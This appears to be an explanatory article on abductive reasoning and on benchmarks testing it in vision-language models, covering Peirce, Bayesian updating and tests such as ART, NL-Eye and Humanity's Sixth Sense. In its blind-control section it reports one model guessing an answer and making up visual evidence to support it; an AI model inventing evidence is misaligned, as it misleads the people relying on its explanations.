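# Evaluating abductive reasoning from incomplete information in vision-language models

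## What is abductive reasoning from incomplete information?

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, is inference from observations to the hypothesis that would best explain them. A doctor uses it to infer a disease from symptoms, and a mechanic uses it to infer a loose part from a rattle. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so the conclusion is a guess, sometimes a very good one, that new evidence may overturn. In the 2020s, researchers began testing vision-language models on such problems. These models are AI systems that take images or video together with text and answer in text. Photographs are suitable for these tests because nearly any photograph is a partial observation, meaning it leaves out facts relevant to the answer. The missing facts may concern what is outside the frame, what is behind a wall, or what happened before the photograph was taken.

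A resident opens the curtains at six in the morning and sees a wet street. Rain would explain it, but so would the city's cleaning truck, which sprays the road on some nights. The wet asphalt alone doesn't show which one happened, though most people would say rain. The resident then looks up at the roofs across the road, which would be wet if it had rained but dry if only the truck had passed.

### Abduction, deduction and induction

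The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term. In his early account, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, abduction and induction were both inversions of a deduction, so that the three kinds of inference rearrange the same three statements:

- Rule: rain wets this street.
- Case: it rained last night.
- Result: the street is wet.

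In deduction, we infer a result from a rule and a case, and the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In induction, we infer the rule from cases and results. For example, someone who sees a wet street after enough rainy nights concludes that rain wets the street. In abduction, we infer the case from the rule and the result. Rain wets the street and the street is wet, so perhaps it rained. This inference would be a fallacy if treated as a deduction, because a truck spraying water could also have wet the street.

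Peirce later found this account inadequate, and in 1903 he gave the version that most writers now repeat. If we observe a surprising fact that would be "a matter of course" if some hypothesis were true, then we have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Peirce made this conclusion deliberately weak, and *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) shows why it has to be. Lavoisier's theory, on which burning combines a substance with oxygen, makes it a matter of course that a burning object goes out in a vacuum. The older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air does too, since a vacuum has no air to receive the phlogiston. The two theories contradict each other, yet Peirce's schema gives us reason to suspect that each is true.

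The schema does not compare a hypothesis with its rivals. In 1965, the philosopher Gilbert Harman added this comparison in his account of "inference to the best explanation", in which one infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. Harman listed some criteria for a better explanation, namely that it is simpler, is more plausible, is less ad hoc, and explains more, but he declined to say how to weigh them. Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean this comparative form of inference.

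New information can also undermine an abductive conclusion even if no one has made a mistake, whereas adding a premise to a valid deduction never removes its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of two friends, Tim and Harry, who fell out badly but are later seen jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up. That inference is no longer convincing once we learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss, although this new fact contradicts none of the old ones. Likewise, dry roofs undermine the inference from a wet street to rain.

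By 1903 Peirce treated the three kinds of reasoning as successive stages of a single inquiry. In the resident's case, abduction is the guess that it rained, deduction is the inference that the roofs should then be wet too, and induction, in Peirce's sense, is testing that prediction by looking at the roofs. Peirce considered abduction the most fertile and the least secure of the three.

### The wet street in numbers

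Probability theory gives the comparison between rain and truck an exact form. Bayes' rule states that the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E is in, the posterior, is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The divisor P(E) is the same for every hypothesis being compared, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

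Suppose it rains one night in five and the truck comes one night in ten. Rain leaves the street wet at six in the morning nine times out of ten, but the truck does so only six times out of ten because it leaves a thinner layer of water that often dries by then. For simplicity, assume that only one of the two happened and that nothing else could have wet the street.

| | Rain | Cleaning truck |
|---|---|---|
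| Prior | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of a wet street | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| **Posterior after seeing the street** | **0.75** | **0.25** |
| Likelihood of dry roofs | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| New prior × likelihood | 0.0375 | 0.2375 |
| **Posterior after seeing dry roofs** | **0.14** | **0.86** |

The posterior from the first observation serves as the prior for the second. Multiplying in this way assumes that, once the cause is known, the state of the street gives no further information about the roofs. Before the roofs are checked, rain is three times as probable as the truck. Seeing dry roofs makes the truck about six times as probable as rain. Wet roofs would have raised the probability of rain to 98%.

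The same figures show in advance how much checking the roofs would help. A resident who answers "rain" from the wet asphalt alone will be right 75% of the time. One who first checks the roofs and then names the more likely cause will be right 95% of the time (0.7125 for wet roofs and rain, plus 0.2375 for dry roofs and the truck). Checking the gutter instead would not help if water runs there equally often after rain and after the truck, because the odds would stay at three to one. Evidence helps to the extent that the rival explanations predict it with different probabilities, so a reasoner who can choose where to look should look where those predictions differ most.

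This calculation has a weakness, because its two posteriors add up to one only if there are no other possible causes. If the real cause had been a burst water main under the road, the resident would still have become 86% sure, wrongly, that it was the truck. No later evidence could have raised the probability of a burst main above zero, because the calculation left it out. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this objection to inference to the best explanation in general, arguing that the best explanation someone has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot".

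One reply is to add "none of the above" as a further hypothesis. This completes the list, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a hypothesis makes no definite predictions. For example, nobody can say how probable dry roofs are if the cause is neither rain nor a truck without naming another cause. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton proposed instead that the best explanation must also be good enough in its own right, though there is still no criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion to say that the best available explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals, which means it could still be false. Both proposals allow a reasoner to rank the candidates without declaring any of them true.

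### Why explanation may not reduce to probability

Bayes' rule does not mention explanation. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the rule already captures whatever was sound in abduction, others as a sign that it leaves something out. One argument that it leaves something out concerns priors. Probability theory specifies how to revise probabilities but not which ones to start with, and on the mainstream Bayesian view any starting probabilities are acceptable if they obey the axioms. Lipton argued that judgements of explanatory quality should fill this gap. Another argument concerns theories that make identical predictions, such as Einstein's special relativity and Lorentz's version of the ether theory. Their likelihoods are the same for every observation, yet many philosophers of science hold that relativity explains the phenomena better because it does without the ether. A Bayesian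 can answer that the simpler theory deserves a higher prior, but this again raises the question of where priors come from.

Some philosophers take a bolder position and hold that a good explanation deserves a higher probability than Bayes' rule assigns. Van Fraassen objected that anyone who updates this way will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Defenders reply that the loss may be worth accepting if the rule gets to the truth sooner. Igor Douven, who wrote the Stanford entry and is one of these defenders, cites results in which such rules give the true hypothesis a high probability faster on average. The psychological evidence is mixed. In one set of experiments, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations were also more accurate, but the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people can grossly overrate the probability of simple explanations.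 Dellsén takes a middle view and treats abductive reasoning as a set of strategies for approximating probabilistic reasoning. In the wet-streets example, the dispute makes little practical difference because the explanation people find best is usually also the more probable one.

### Hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection

As the burst water main example shows, abduction involves both hypothesis generation, which means producing an explanation without a supplied list, and hypothesis selection, which means choosing the best explanation from a supplied list.

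Peirce mostly used "abduction" to mean generating hypotheses, and he called it the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. The modern term refers to assessing hypotheses that have already been proposed. Peirce's own schema doesn't fit neatly into either category. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the hypothesis already appears in the premise "if A were true", so the reasoner must have thought of it before the inference starts (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts this objection in *Peirce on Abduction*). Lipton later combined the two tasks, with a reasoner first producing a short list of plausible candidates and then picking the best. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, adopts this sequence as its working definition because researchers had been using one word for both tasks, which made their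 results hard to compare. The survey also counts judging a single proposed explanation as selection.

The difference matters for testing. A question that shows the wet street and offers "rain", "a cleaning truck", "a burst main" and "a street party" supplies the explanations for the model. It is easy to score, and as long as the true cause is listed, the model doesn't have to choose from a bad lot. An open question ("Why is the street wet?") requires the model to generate explanations itself. It is harder to score, because "it rained", "there was a shower overnight" and "bad weather" may or may not count as the same answer, and the picture may support several different answers. A model could do well at either task and badly at the other. For example, it might rank the truck correctly when it is listed but never suggest one unprompted.

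### How the evidence arrives

Tests also differ in how the model receives the evidence, and *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three modes.

In the first mode, the model receives all the information the test will provide at once, though this may still be far from enough to settle the question. For example, the model gets a photograph of the street, which may or may not show the roofs, and gives one answer. A test that scores this one answer is called a single-round test.

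Staged evidence is shown to the model in a fixed order that the model cannot influence, with a chance to answer after each picture. For example, the model might see the asphalt, then the gutter, then the roofs. If it answers "rain" after the first picture, it should change its answer to "truck" after the third. Because the model does not choose what it sees, a failure to change its answer cannot result from looking in the wrong place.

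Sought evidence depends on the model's own questions or actions. The model might turn a camera, walk down the street or ask a neighbour whether the roofs are wet. It has to work out that checking the roofs would help and checking the gutter would not, and it has to decide when it has seen enough. Two models may gather different evidence about the same street, so a wrong final answer may reflect a poor search, a poor inference from good evidence, or both. Tests with staged evidence and tests with sought evidence both have multiple rounds.

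### What a vision-language model does with a picture

The most common design for a vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents some of its content and surroundings. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything so far, and adds one of the likely tokens to the answer. For video, the system usually processes a sample of frames. Some newer models learn from pictures and text together from the start, instead of adding an encoder to a finished language model, but they also write their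 answers token by token.

A model built this way can reach a wrong answer in at least two ways. The image encoding may lose the difference between a damp roof and a dry one, in which case later reasoning cannot recover it. Or the encoding may preserve the difference, but the language model may fail to use it because the training text connects wet streets with rain much more often than with trucks.

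Because that training text influences its answers, a model can also be right without using the picture. Two measures help detect this. Chance level is the expected score from random guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and one right answer. On a hundred such questions, random guessing would usually get between 17 and 33 right. Open questions have no fixed chance level. It is normally close to zero, though giving a stock answer such as "it rained" will score some points if rain is often the correct answer.

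The other baseline is a blind control, in which testers remove the images but keep the text. If the options are "rain", "a cleaning truck", "a burst main" and "a street party", a model that can't see the street does best to pick rain, which has the highest prior probability. Suppose that a model scores 60% with the images and 45% without them on four-option questions. Its score with the images is 35 points above the 25% expected by chance, but the images account for only 15 of those points. Even 15 may be too high, because a model may refuse to answer or behave oddly when a question mentions a missing image, and its blind score will then understate how much the text reveals.

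## What do single-round tests of visual abduction ask?

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large test of everyday abduction for language models, a text-only collection of very short stories with the middle missing, called ART. Later tests also left out information but presented the evidence visually. *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (Hessel, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sherlock, a dataset of inferences that people drew from details of photographs. *Visual Abductive Reasoning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used videos with one event hidden. *NL-EYE* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) presented the hypotheses as images too.

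| Test | Size | What the model receives | What it must do | Humans | Best model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 20,000 stories, 200,000 hypotheses | First and last sentence of a story | Choose between two possible middles | 91.4% right | 68.9% right |
| Sherlock (comparison task) | 103,000 images, 363,000 inferences | A photograph with a marked region | Rank about ten inferences | 42.3 (chance is 0) | 27.1 |
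| Visual Abductive Reasoning | 8,606 examples from 3,718 videos | A video with one event blacked out | Describe the missing event | 147.8 on CIDEr, a word-overlap score | 30.8 |
| NL-Eye | 350 sets of three images | A premise image and two hypothesis images | Choose the hypothesis that fits better | 85% right | 60% right in both orders |

Each row uses its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row. The model scores are also dated, as the newest is from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

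### Choosing the middle of a story

In one ART story, Jenny cleans her house and goes to work, leaving a window slightly open. When she comes home, the house is a mess. The model gets these two observations and two hypotheses about what happened in between, and must choose the more plausible hypothesis. Here the best explanation is that a thief broke in.

A good answer has to take both observations into account. Suppose Carl, desperate for flour tortillas, goes to a shop and leaves very frustrated. Given what he came for, it is more likely that the shop had only corn tortillas than that the cashier was rude. A rude cashier would be a good explanation if the frustrated shopper had been picked at random.

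Bhagavatula and colleagues used the first and last sentences of five-sentence stories as observations. Crowd workers wrote plausible middles, and in a second task workers made implausible versions by changing up to five words. The researchers then filtered the options with BERT, a leading language model of the time, and kept pairs that were hard for BERT to tell apart. This lowered BERT's accuracy from 88% to 68.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The filter therefore created part of the gap between BERT and humans. When the researchers filtered with another model, GPT, BERT scored 72%.

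BERT also did fairly well with most of the story missing. It scored 59.5% when given only the two hypotheses and 66.6% when given the last sentence as well. Adding the first sentence raised the score by only about two points, so BERT was barely doing the joint reasoning that Carl's story requires.

Choice accuracy depends entirely on the answer key, though it cannot penalise unusual wording because the model writes nothing. Bhagavatula and colleagues asked workers what was wrong with the rejected hypothesis in 1,000 test items. In 22% of cases, it made a coherent story that was merely less plausible than the other, and a reader with different background assumptions could reasonably choose it. *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023) criticises ART for relying on crowd workers' unstated assumptions, which differ from person to person.

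Newer models have closed the gap with humans on this task. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) reports a score of 86.2% for Llama 3.1 70B but warns that test items may have leaked into the model's training data. In late 2026, Salimi and colleagues included ART in AbductionBench, where GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and two other strong models scored between 88% and 94% on single-choice questions. These scores are about the human level, though with a sample of 50 items the margin of error is roughly seven points either way.

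### Ranking inferences about a photograph

To build Sherlock, Hessel and colleagues showed crowd workers a photograph or a film still and asked for three to five observations. Each observation consisted of a visible clue, a box drawn around it, and an inference that went beyond what the picture showed. From the clue "wet pavement", one worker inferred that it had rained recently. Workers marked 31% of their inferences as definitely true, 51% as likely and 18% as possible.

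Hessel and colleagues had the model score how plausible each proposed inference is, given the image and a marked region. They decided against grading written answers because there was so much uncertainty, and a model could answer "this is a photo" every time, which is always correct but explains nothing. They used the plausibility scores in three tasks.

In the retrieval task, the model ranks about 1,000 inferences, only one of which a worker wrote for that region. The best model was a version of CLIP, a system that learns to match images with text, that the researchers had trained further on Sherlock. It ranked the right inference 16th on average, compared with about 495th by chance, and ranked it first 33% of the time. The other inferences come at random from other pictures, and some may also fit this one. If someone had written "there was a storm this morning" about a different wet street,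 a model that ranked that sentence first would be marked wrong.

In the localization task, the model instead starts with an inference and must find the region of the picture that supports it. The model got 87% right when matching a picture's inferences to human-drawn boxes, compared with 92% for a human, but only 41% when it had to pick the region from 100 program-generated boxes.

In the comparison task, the model orders about ten plausible inferences, none of them the original. Hessel and colleagues scored the share of pairs ordered as human raters did, rescaled so that random ordering gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 100. The human score of 42.3 means that people agreed with each other on about 71% of pairs, while the best model agreed with human raters on 64%.

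This rule accepts several explanations, but it rewards agreement with common opinion. If raters attribute wet asphalt to rain, a model that notices dry roofs in the background and favors a street-cleaning truck will lose points, even though it used more of the evidence.

In a control without images, a text model given the worker's own description of the clue scored 19.3 on the comparison task, against 27.1 for the best model with images. From "chipped paint and rusted umbrella poles", the text model inferred that the area was in disrepair. The worker had inferred that nobody takes this beach furniture inside at night, but the description alone doesn't show that the furniture is on a beach. Later, *RCA* (2023) raised the best comparison score to 31.7, or about 66% of pairs, though that result is now dated too.

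### Describing a missing event

In one video from the Visual Abductive Reasoning dataset, a man falls off a running horse, lies hurt on the ground, and then goes to hospital. The model receives the video with the middle event blacked out and has to write a sentence for each event, including the hidden one. In a second item from the same video, the hospital visit is hidden instead. The model then has to predict what happened next, because going to hospital does not explain the fall. Liang and colleagues count both tasks as abduction, a broader definition than usual.

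They also built a model for the task, called REASONER. Its encoder represents each visible event as a list of numbers and starts with a blank for the hidden one. It fills the blank from the visible events, weighting each one by what it shows and how far before or after the gap it comes. The model then writes a first sentence for every event and revises all of them in three further passes, relying more on sentences with higher confidence scores. During training, an extra objective pushed its representation of the hidden event towards the one it would have computed from the real footage. The encoder and the revision passes together raised its CIDEr score, averaged over all events, from 30.0 to 36.1.

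BLEU and the newer CIDEr measure word overlap between an answer and a human-written reference sentence. BLEU is based on how many of the answer's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. Suppose the reference for the wet street is "it rained last night". The answer "there was a shower overnight" shares no words with it, while "it snowed last night" shares three out of four, so the wrong explanation gets the higher score.

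Automatic scores can differ greatly from human judgments. In ART's writing task, hypotheses written by people scored only 8.25 out of 100 on BLEU, although other people judged 96% of them correct. In the video test, REASONER's descriptions of the visible events scored 38 on CIDEr, compared with 156 for people's descriptions. Yet when volunteers compared the two directly, they found REASONER's at least as good in 51% of cases.

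Word overlap also ranks models poorly. *AbductiveMLLM* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the dataset without extra training. It scored 7.3 on CIDEr for the hidden events, almost the same as the 7.1 of VTrans, a captioning model from 2018. When the hidden event was a dive into a pool, VTrans wrote that a man speaks to the camera and starts playing an instrument. When it was a man throwing a frisbee for his dog, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the two were training or playing with a frisbee, which is vague but fits the video. GPT-4o-mini is surely better at abduction than VTrans, and it probably lost points because it had never seen the dataset's clipped style of sentence. The paper's own model, also called AbductiveMLLM, was trained on the dataset and scored 57, still far below the human 148.

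Alternatively, a language model can judge whether an answer matches the reference in meaning, as Salimi and colleagues did in AbductionBench. Such a judge can ignore differences in wording, but it may still reject an explanation that fits the evidence if its content differs from the reference. On ART, Qwen-3.5-27B chose the right hypothesis 92% of the time when it reasoned step by step, but the judge accepted only about 53% of the hypotheses that Qwen wrote itself. Part of this drop is probably because writing a hypothesis is harder than choosing one, and part may be because the judge rejected sound explanations that were not in the reference.

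### Choosing between pictures

NL-Eye also tests hypothesis selection, but its hypotheses are images instead of text. In one item, the premise image shows a man with a broken leg, and the two hypothesis images show a wet floor with and without a warning sign. The image without the sign is the better explanation, because a sign would have made the man more careful. Like the video dataset, NL-Eye includes prediction items. One premise shows carrots next to a grater, and the model has to choose between a bowl of grated carrots and a bowl of carrot cubes.

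Ventura and colleagues used AI tools to generate the images from human-written scenes. They kept the people and settings consistent within each set of three so that visual style would not give away the answer.

The researchers found that a model's choice often depended on which hypothesis came first. They therefore showed each item twice, with the order of the hypotheses swapped, and gave credit only if the model chose the right image both times. Random guessing earns 25% under this rule. They also added a deliberately simple baseline that uses only the top-left pixel of each hypothesis image and might, for example, choose the image where that pixel is brighter. It scores 50% because it always chooses the same image, whatever the order.

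Most models scored below the pixel baseline. GPT-4o beat it, scoring 60% when the three images were combined into one. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51% with separate images, only a few more correct answers than the baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%, and the open model LLaVA 1.6 scored 14%.

These results do not show that the models extracted less from the images than the pixel rule did. With the combined picture, Gemini was right 82% of the time when the correct hypothesis came second and 46% when it came first. Its average of 64% is well above the pixel rule's 50%, but its official score was 43% because it had to be right in both orders. Order affected GPT-4o even more when the images were separate. It almost always chose the first image, so it was right 97% of the time when the correct hypothesis came first and 16% when it came second, and its official score was 16%. Changing an answer when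 the pictures are reordered is a serious fault. But order does not affect the pixel rule, so comparing the models' official scores with its score does not separate this fault from a lack of understanding.

Ventura and colleagues also had models rate one hypothesis at a time from 1 to 10, and counted a pair of ratings as correct if the better hypothesis got the higher number. People did about as well at rating (83%) as at choosing (85%). No model scored above 50%, and random ratings score 45%. The researchers concluded that comparison is easier for models than rating. This holds for the stronger models, such as Gemini (51% for choosing, 42% for rating, with separate images) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (49% and 38%). LLaVA scored higher at rating (42%) than at choosing (14%), but the rule about order lowered its choosing score.

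The rating rule can also misgrade an answer, because it counts a tie as wrong. A model that gives both hypotheses 8 out of 10 gets no credit, even if both deserve that score. The first version of *NL-EYE* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a less likely hypothesis can have a reasonable explanation. One premise shows a wallet with a family photo, and the answer key prefers a man's hand with a wedding ring to one without. The man without a ring might be married but not wear one, or he might have lost his wife.

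The models also had to explain their choices. Crowd workers read the explanations of correct choices, and an explanation passed if at least one worker thought it justified the answer. People's explanations passed 95% of the time, and those of the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 50% of the time. When GPT-4o checked whether each explanation matched one of several reference explanations, Claude's pass rate fell to 26%. The references included the original explanation and others from crowd workers, but they still appear to have missed many explanations that a human reader would accept.

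### Seeing or inferring

Ventura and colleagues replaced the images with the short scene descriptions behind them to find out whether the models were misreading the pictures or drawing the wrong conclusions from them. GPT-4o then scored 80%, and GPT-4 and two Claude models scored between 78% and 81%, close to the human result with images. Changing the order of the hypotheses now shifted scores by at most seven points. With captions written by vision-language models instead, GPT-4o scored only 29% to 40%. The researchers concluded that the models could do the reasoning and mainly had trouble interpreting the images.

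Besides making up for poor visual perception, the descriptions pick out the details that matter, because the people who wrote them knew what the item was about. For the carrots, they mention a grater, a bowl with a lot of grated carrots, and a bowl with carrot cubes, but leave out the table, the light and everything else in the pictures. A model working from the images has to select the relevant details itself, which is arguably part of abduction. Ventura and colleagues suspected that the models' captions failed because some left out necessary details and others included too many. This could come from misjudging relevance as much as from misperceiving the images.

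Their own error analysis suggests the same thing. In the first version of the paper, Ventura and colleagues read 120 explanations that Gemini 1.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 gave for wrong choices. In some, the model overlooked a key detail, which may be a failure of perception. In others, it recognised the detail but misunderstood its significance, or argued logically for the less plausible hypothesis. All three models had trouble with the order and duration of events, and 30% of Claude's errors came from irrelevant differences in visual style. If these explanations reflect how the models chose, some errors occurred after the model had correctly recognised what was in the picture.

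No one seems to have published NL-Eye scores for newer models, so it is unclear how much of this diagnosis still applies.

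## How well do current models explain a scene shown all at once?

The best recent evidence comes from Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS), a single-round test that Scale AI and Elorian released in October 2026. In one task, a man in green stands in a road as a marching band approaches, and the model must explain why he isn't crossing when nothing blocks his path. The phone or camera in his hands shows that he has stopped to take a picture of the band. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that he was accompanying the parade.

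*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models on 522 tasks of this sort, 288 with an image and 234 with a video. The videos last from a few seconds to 28 minutes, with a median of 76 seconds. People got 93.1% of the tasks right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the paper, got 53.6%.

### How the test works

The model receives the image or video with a question and has to write its own explanation instead of selecting one. Each task has a reference answer and a rubric listing the facts a correct answer must state. Most rubrics (71.5%) list one fact. The others list several, and an answer that misses any of them counts as wrong.

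Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, marks the models' answers. It receives the question, the rubric and the reference answer, but not the image or video. It is instructed to give no credit for hedging, so a model would score nothing for answering that the man in green was either photographing the band or marching with it.

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash mark the answers of five models. The three judges agreed on 95.2% of answers and ranked the models in the same order. The researchers found no sign that the third judge, Claude Opus 5, favoured its own answers. The marking is therefore consistent, but a mistake in a reference answer would mislead all three judges, because none of them was given the media.

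Reviewers tried to catch such mistakes beforehand. Annotators drafted 3,466 tasks, and each had to pass three rounds of independent review. The first round left 1,164, the second 559 and the third 522, or 15.1% of the drafts. Drafts failed the first round either because the picture already showed the answer or because reviewers did not agree on one. The rules also excluded questions that need specialist knowledge.

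Requiring agreement partly solves a problem with older tests such as ART and NL-Eye, where the rejected answer was sometimes reasonable. But it also excludes most scenes with several plausible explanations, even though such scenes are common in everyday abduction. And it ensures a high human score, because the set includes only tasks on which several people had already agreed.

Some of the remaining answers are debatable. When asked who was paying the least attention in a meeting, GPT-6 Astra named a man who was looking at the camera instead of the speaker. The reference answer is a woman who was looking down, but people also look down to take notes. Guo and colleagues say they treat results on beliefs and motives as agreement with their annotators, not as facts about the people in the pictures.

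### The scores

Twenty of the 25 models scored below 40%. The exceptions were GPT-6 Astra (53.6%), GPT-6.1 Sol (46.6%), Claude Opus 5.5 (44.6%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (41.6%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (40.8%), each with a margin of error of about four points. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, has since added a score of 55.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is too close to GPT-6 Astra's score to tell which model is better.

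Scores have risen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, about 24 points less than GPT-6 Astra, which belongs to a different model line. The next Sol model, GPT-6 Sol, reached only 31.2%, but GPT-6.1 Sol then gained another 15 points. Anthropic's Opus line went from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 30.5% for Opus 5 and 44.6% for Opus 5.5. Because scores can change this much between neighbouring versions, the gap to humans, measured on the models of autumn 2026, is little guide to where progress will stop.

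The human score comes from 20 annotators who, like the models, wrote free-form answers. They said they were unsure on 63 tasks but still got 85.7% of those right.

In the blind control, which withholds the media, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. It got 67 tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only four every time. Many of the correct guesses were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. Others were on questions that give away too much. One asks what recent process created the "muddy channel" that rescue workers are clearing, and GPT-6 Astra guessed a flash flood and made up visual evidence to match.

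The blind score is probably somewhat too low, because the instructions for this run told the model not to guess if it lacked information. Guessing also helps models that can see the picture. On a question with two possible answers and a one-fact rubric, a model that guesses will be right about half the time, although Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) states that a model can't pass by guessing. Even so, the 47-point fall is large enough to show that GPT-6 Astra needed the images and videos for most of its correct answers.

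### Explanation, prediction and spatial judgement

Four of HSS's 11 subdomains are mainly abductive. They cover what happened before the picture (50 tasks), what is hidden or invisible (58), what is causing the present motion or change (33), and what people believe or want (51). For instance, in one task, the model has to infer the wind's direction from a flag.

Two further subdomains test prediction, such as what a fish will hit if it keeps swimming the same way. Three test spatial judgement, such as whether two more books would fit on a shelf or whether a diver can see a certain fish. The last two, on social roles and on patterns, contain a mix of tasks. In one of the social tasks, the model must decide whether the people around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew preparing it. This also requires abduction, and the clue is the aircraft's open access panels.

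| Kind of task | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (past events, hidden things, mechanisms, motives) | 192 | 55% | 40% | 39% |
| Prediction | 121 | 50% | 52% | 45% |
| Spatial judgement | 118 | 43% | 50% | 40% |
| Social roles and patterns | 91 | 48% | 40% | 37% |

These percentages combine Guo and colleagues' subdomain scores for runs with one attempt per task, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 50% overall. The margins of error are seven to ten points. GPT-6 Astra did best on explanation, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 did better on prediction and spatial judgement, so explanation does not seem to be generally harder for models than the other skills HSS tests. The overall score is a fair rough guide to performance on the abductive part.

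Within that part, models do poorly on motives. On tasks about beliefs and wants, GPT-6 Astra scored 45%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 35% and Claude Opus 5.5 27%. Social understanding, which covers these tasks and the ones on social roles, was the lowest-scoring domain for 21 of the 25 models.

### Why the answers were wrong

Ventura and colleagues concluded from NL-Eye that models could reason well enough but had trouble interpreting images. Guo and colleagues later examined the same question by sorting 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. They attributed 53% to perception errors, where the model misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing. Another 41% were failures to infer something that the scene only implies. In 5%, the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. The remainder gave no definite answer.

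Claude Opus 5 assigned these causes from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It saw neither the picture nor the model's reasoning, and the paper reports no check by a human. This is a serious limitation because different mistakes can lead to the same wrong answer. For the parked aircraft, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "visitors" on all three attempts, according to Elorian. A model might give this answer because it didn't notice the open panels, or because it noticed them but didn't realise what they meant, so whoever assigns the cause has to guess. The 5% for faulty conclusions may well be too low as a result, especially as GPT-6 Astra's answers are only about 30 words long and leave little room to show a mistake in reasoning.

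The split between perception and inference errors also depends on how two large categories are classified. Guo and colleagues count "missed the decisive cue" (21% of all errors) as a failure of inference, but it could just as well be a failure of perception. Moving it would raise perception to 74% of errors and lower inference to 20%. They count misidentifying "an object, person, or role" (20%) as a failure of perception, but telling crew from visitors, for example, often takes inference. Moving only this category would lower perception to 33% and raise inference to 61%.

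Models also tended to fail in the same way. On tasks that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failing models had the same labelled cause. The models may share weaknesses, or Claude Opus 5 may have chosen similar labels because it read the same question and reference answer each time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that perception causes trouble for models. This Google DeepMind test has 544 deliberately easy prompts, some with images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, and across the 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Questions like the one about the mugs require hardly any inference, so a wrong answer is much easier to interpret than one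 in HSS. But they can't show how much of the difficulty in HSS comes from perception.

HSS's rules are meant to exclude questions of pure perception by rejecting any task whose answer becomes obvious in a sharp close-up. Yet one published task asks whether the actors in white costumes are touching any of the other actors, which looks like a question of pure perception. If more such tasks got through, some of the perception errors reflect the choice of questions rather than difficulty explaining scenes.

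### What a closer look adds

If models often miss details, letting them look again should help. Guo and colleagues tried this on 388 of the tasks with Claude Code and Codex, coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. These tools let a model write and run small programs to crop a picture, enlarge part of it or extract more frames from a video. The model then views the result and decides what to do next.

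| Model and tool | Single answer | With the tool | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% | 112 | 30 | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% | 96 | 30 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% | 63 | 33 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% | 53 | 28 | 14 |

All four models improved, and Claude Opus 5 nearly matched GPT-6 Astra's single-answer score. In one video, rugby players react to the final whistle, and the question is which team probably won. Claude Opus 5 first chose the team in dark shirts because it interpreted a kneeling player in white as defeated. With the tool, it extracted up to eight frames per second from the moments after the whistle and enlarged a small group of players. Several players in white had their arms raised, and it changed its answer to the white team, which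 was correct.

Not all of the improvement comes from looking, because the Claude models also wrote 12 to 14 times as much reasoning text in Claude Code as in a single answer. The gains in Codex are smaller but easier to interpret, because the models there wrote at most about twice as much as in a single answer. The comparison can't show whether Claude Code is a better tool than Codex or the Claude models are better at using tools.

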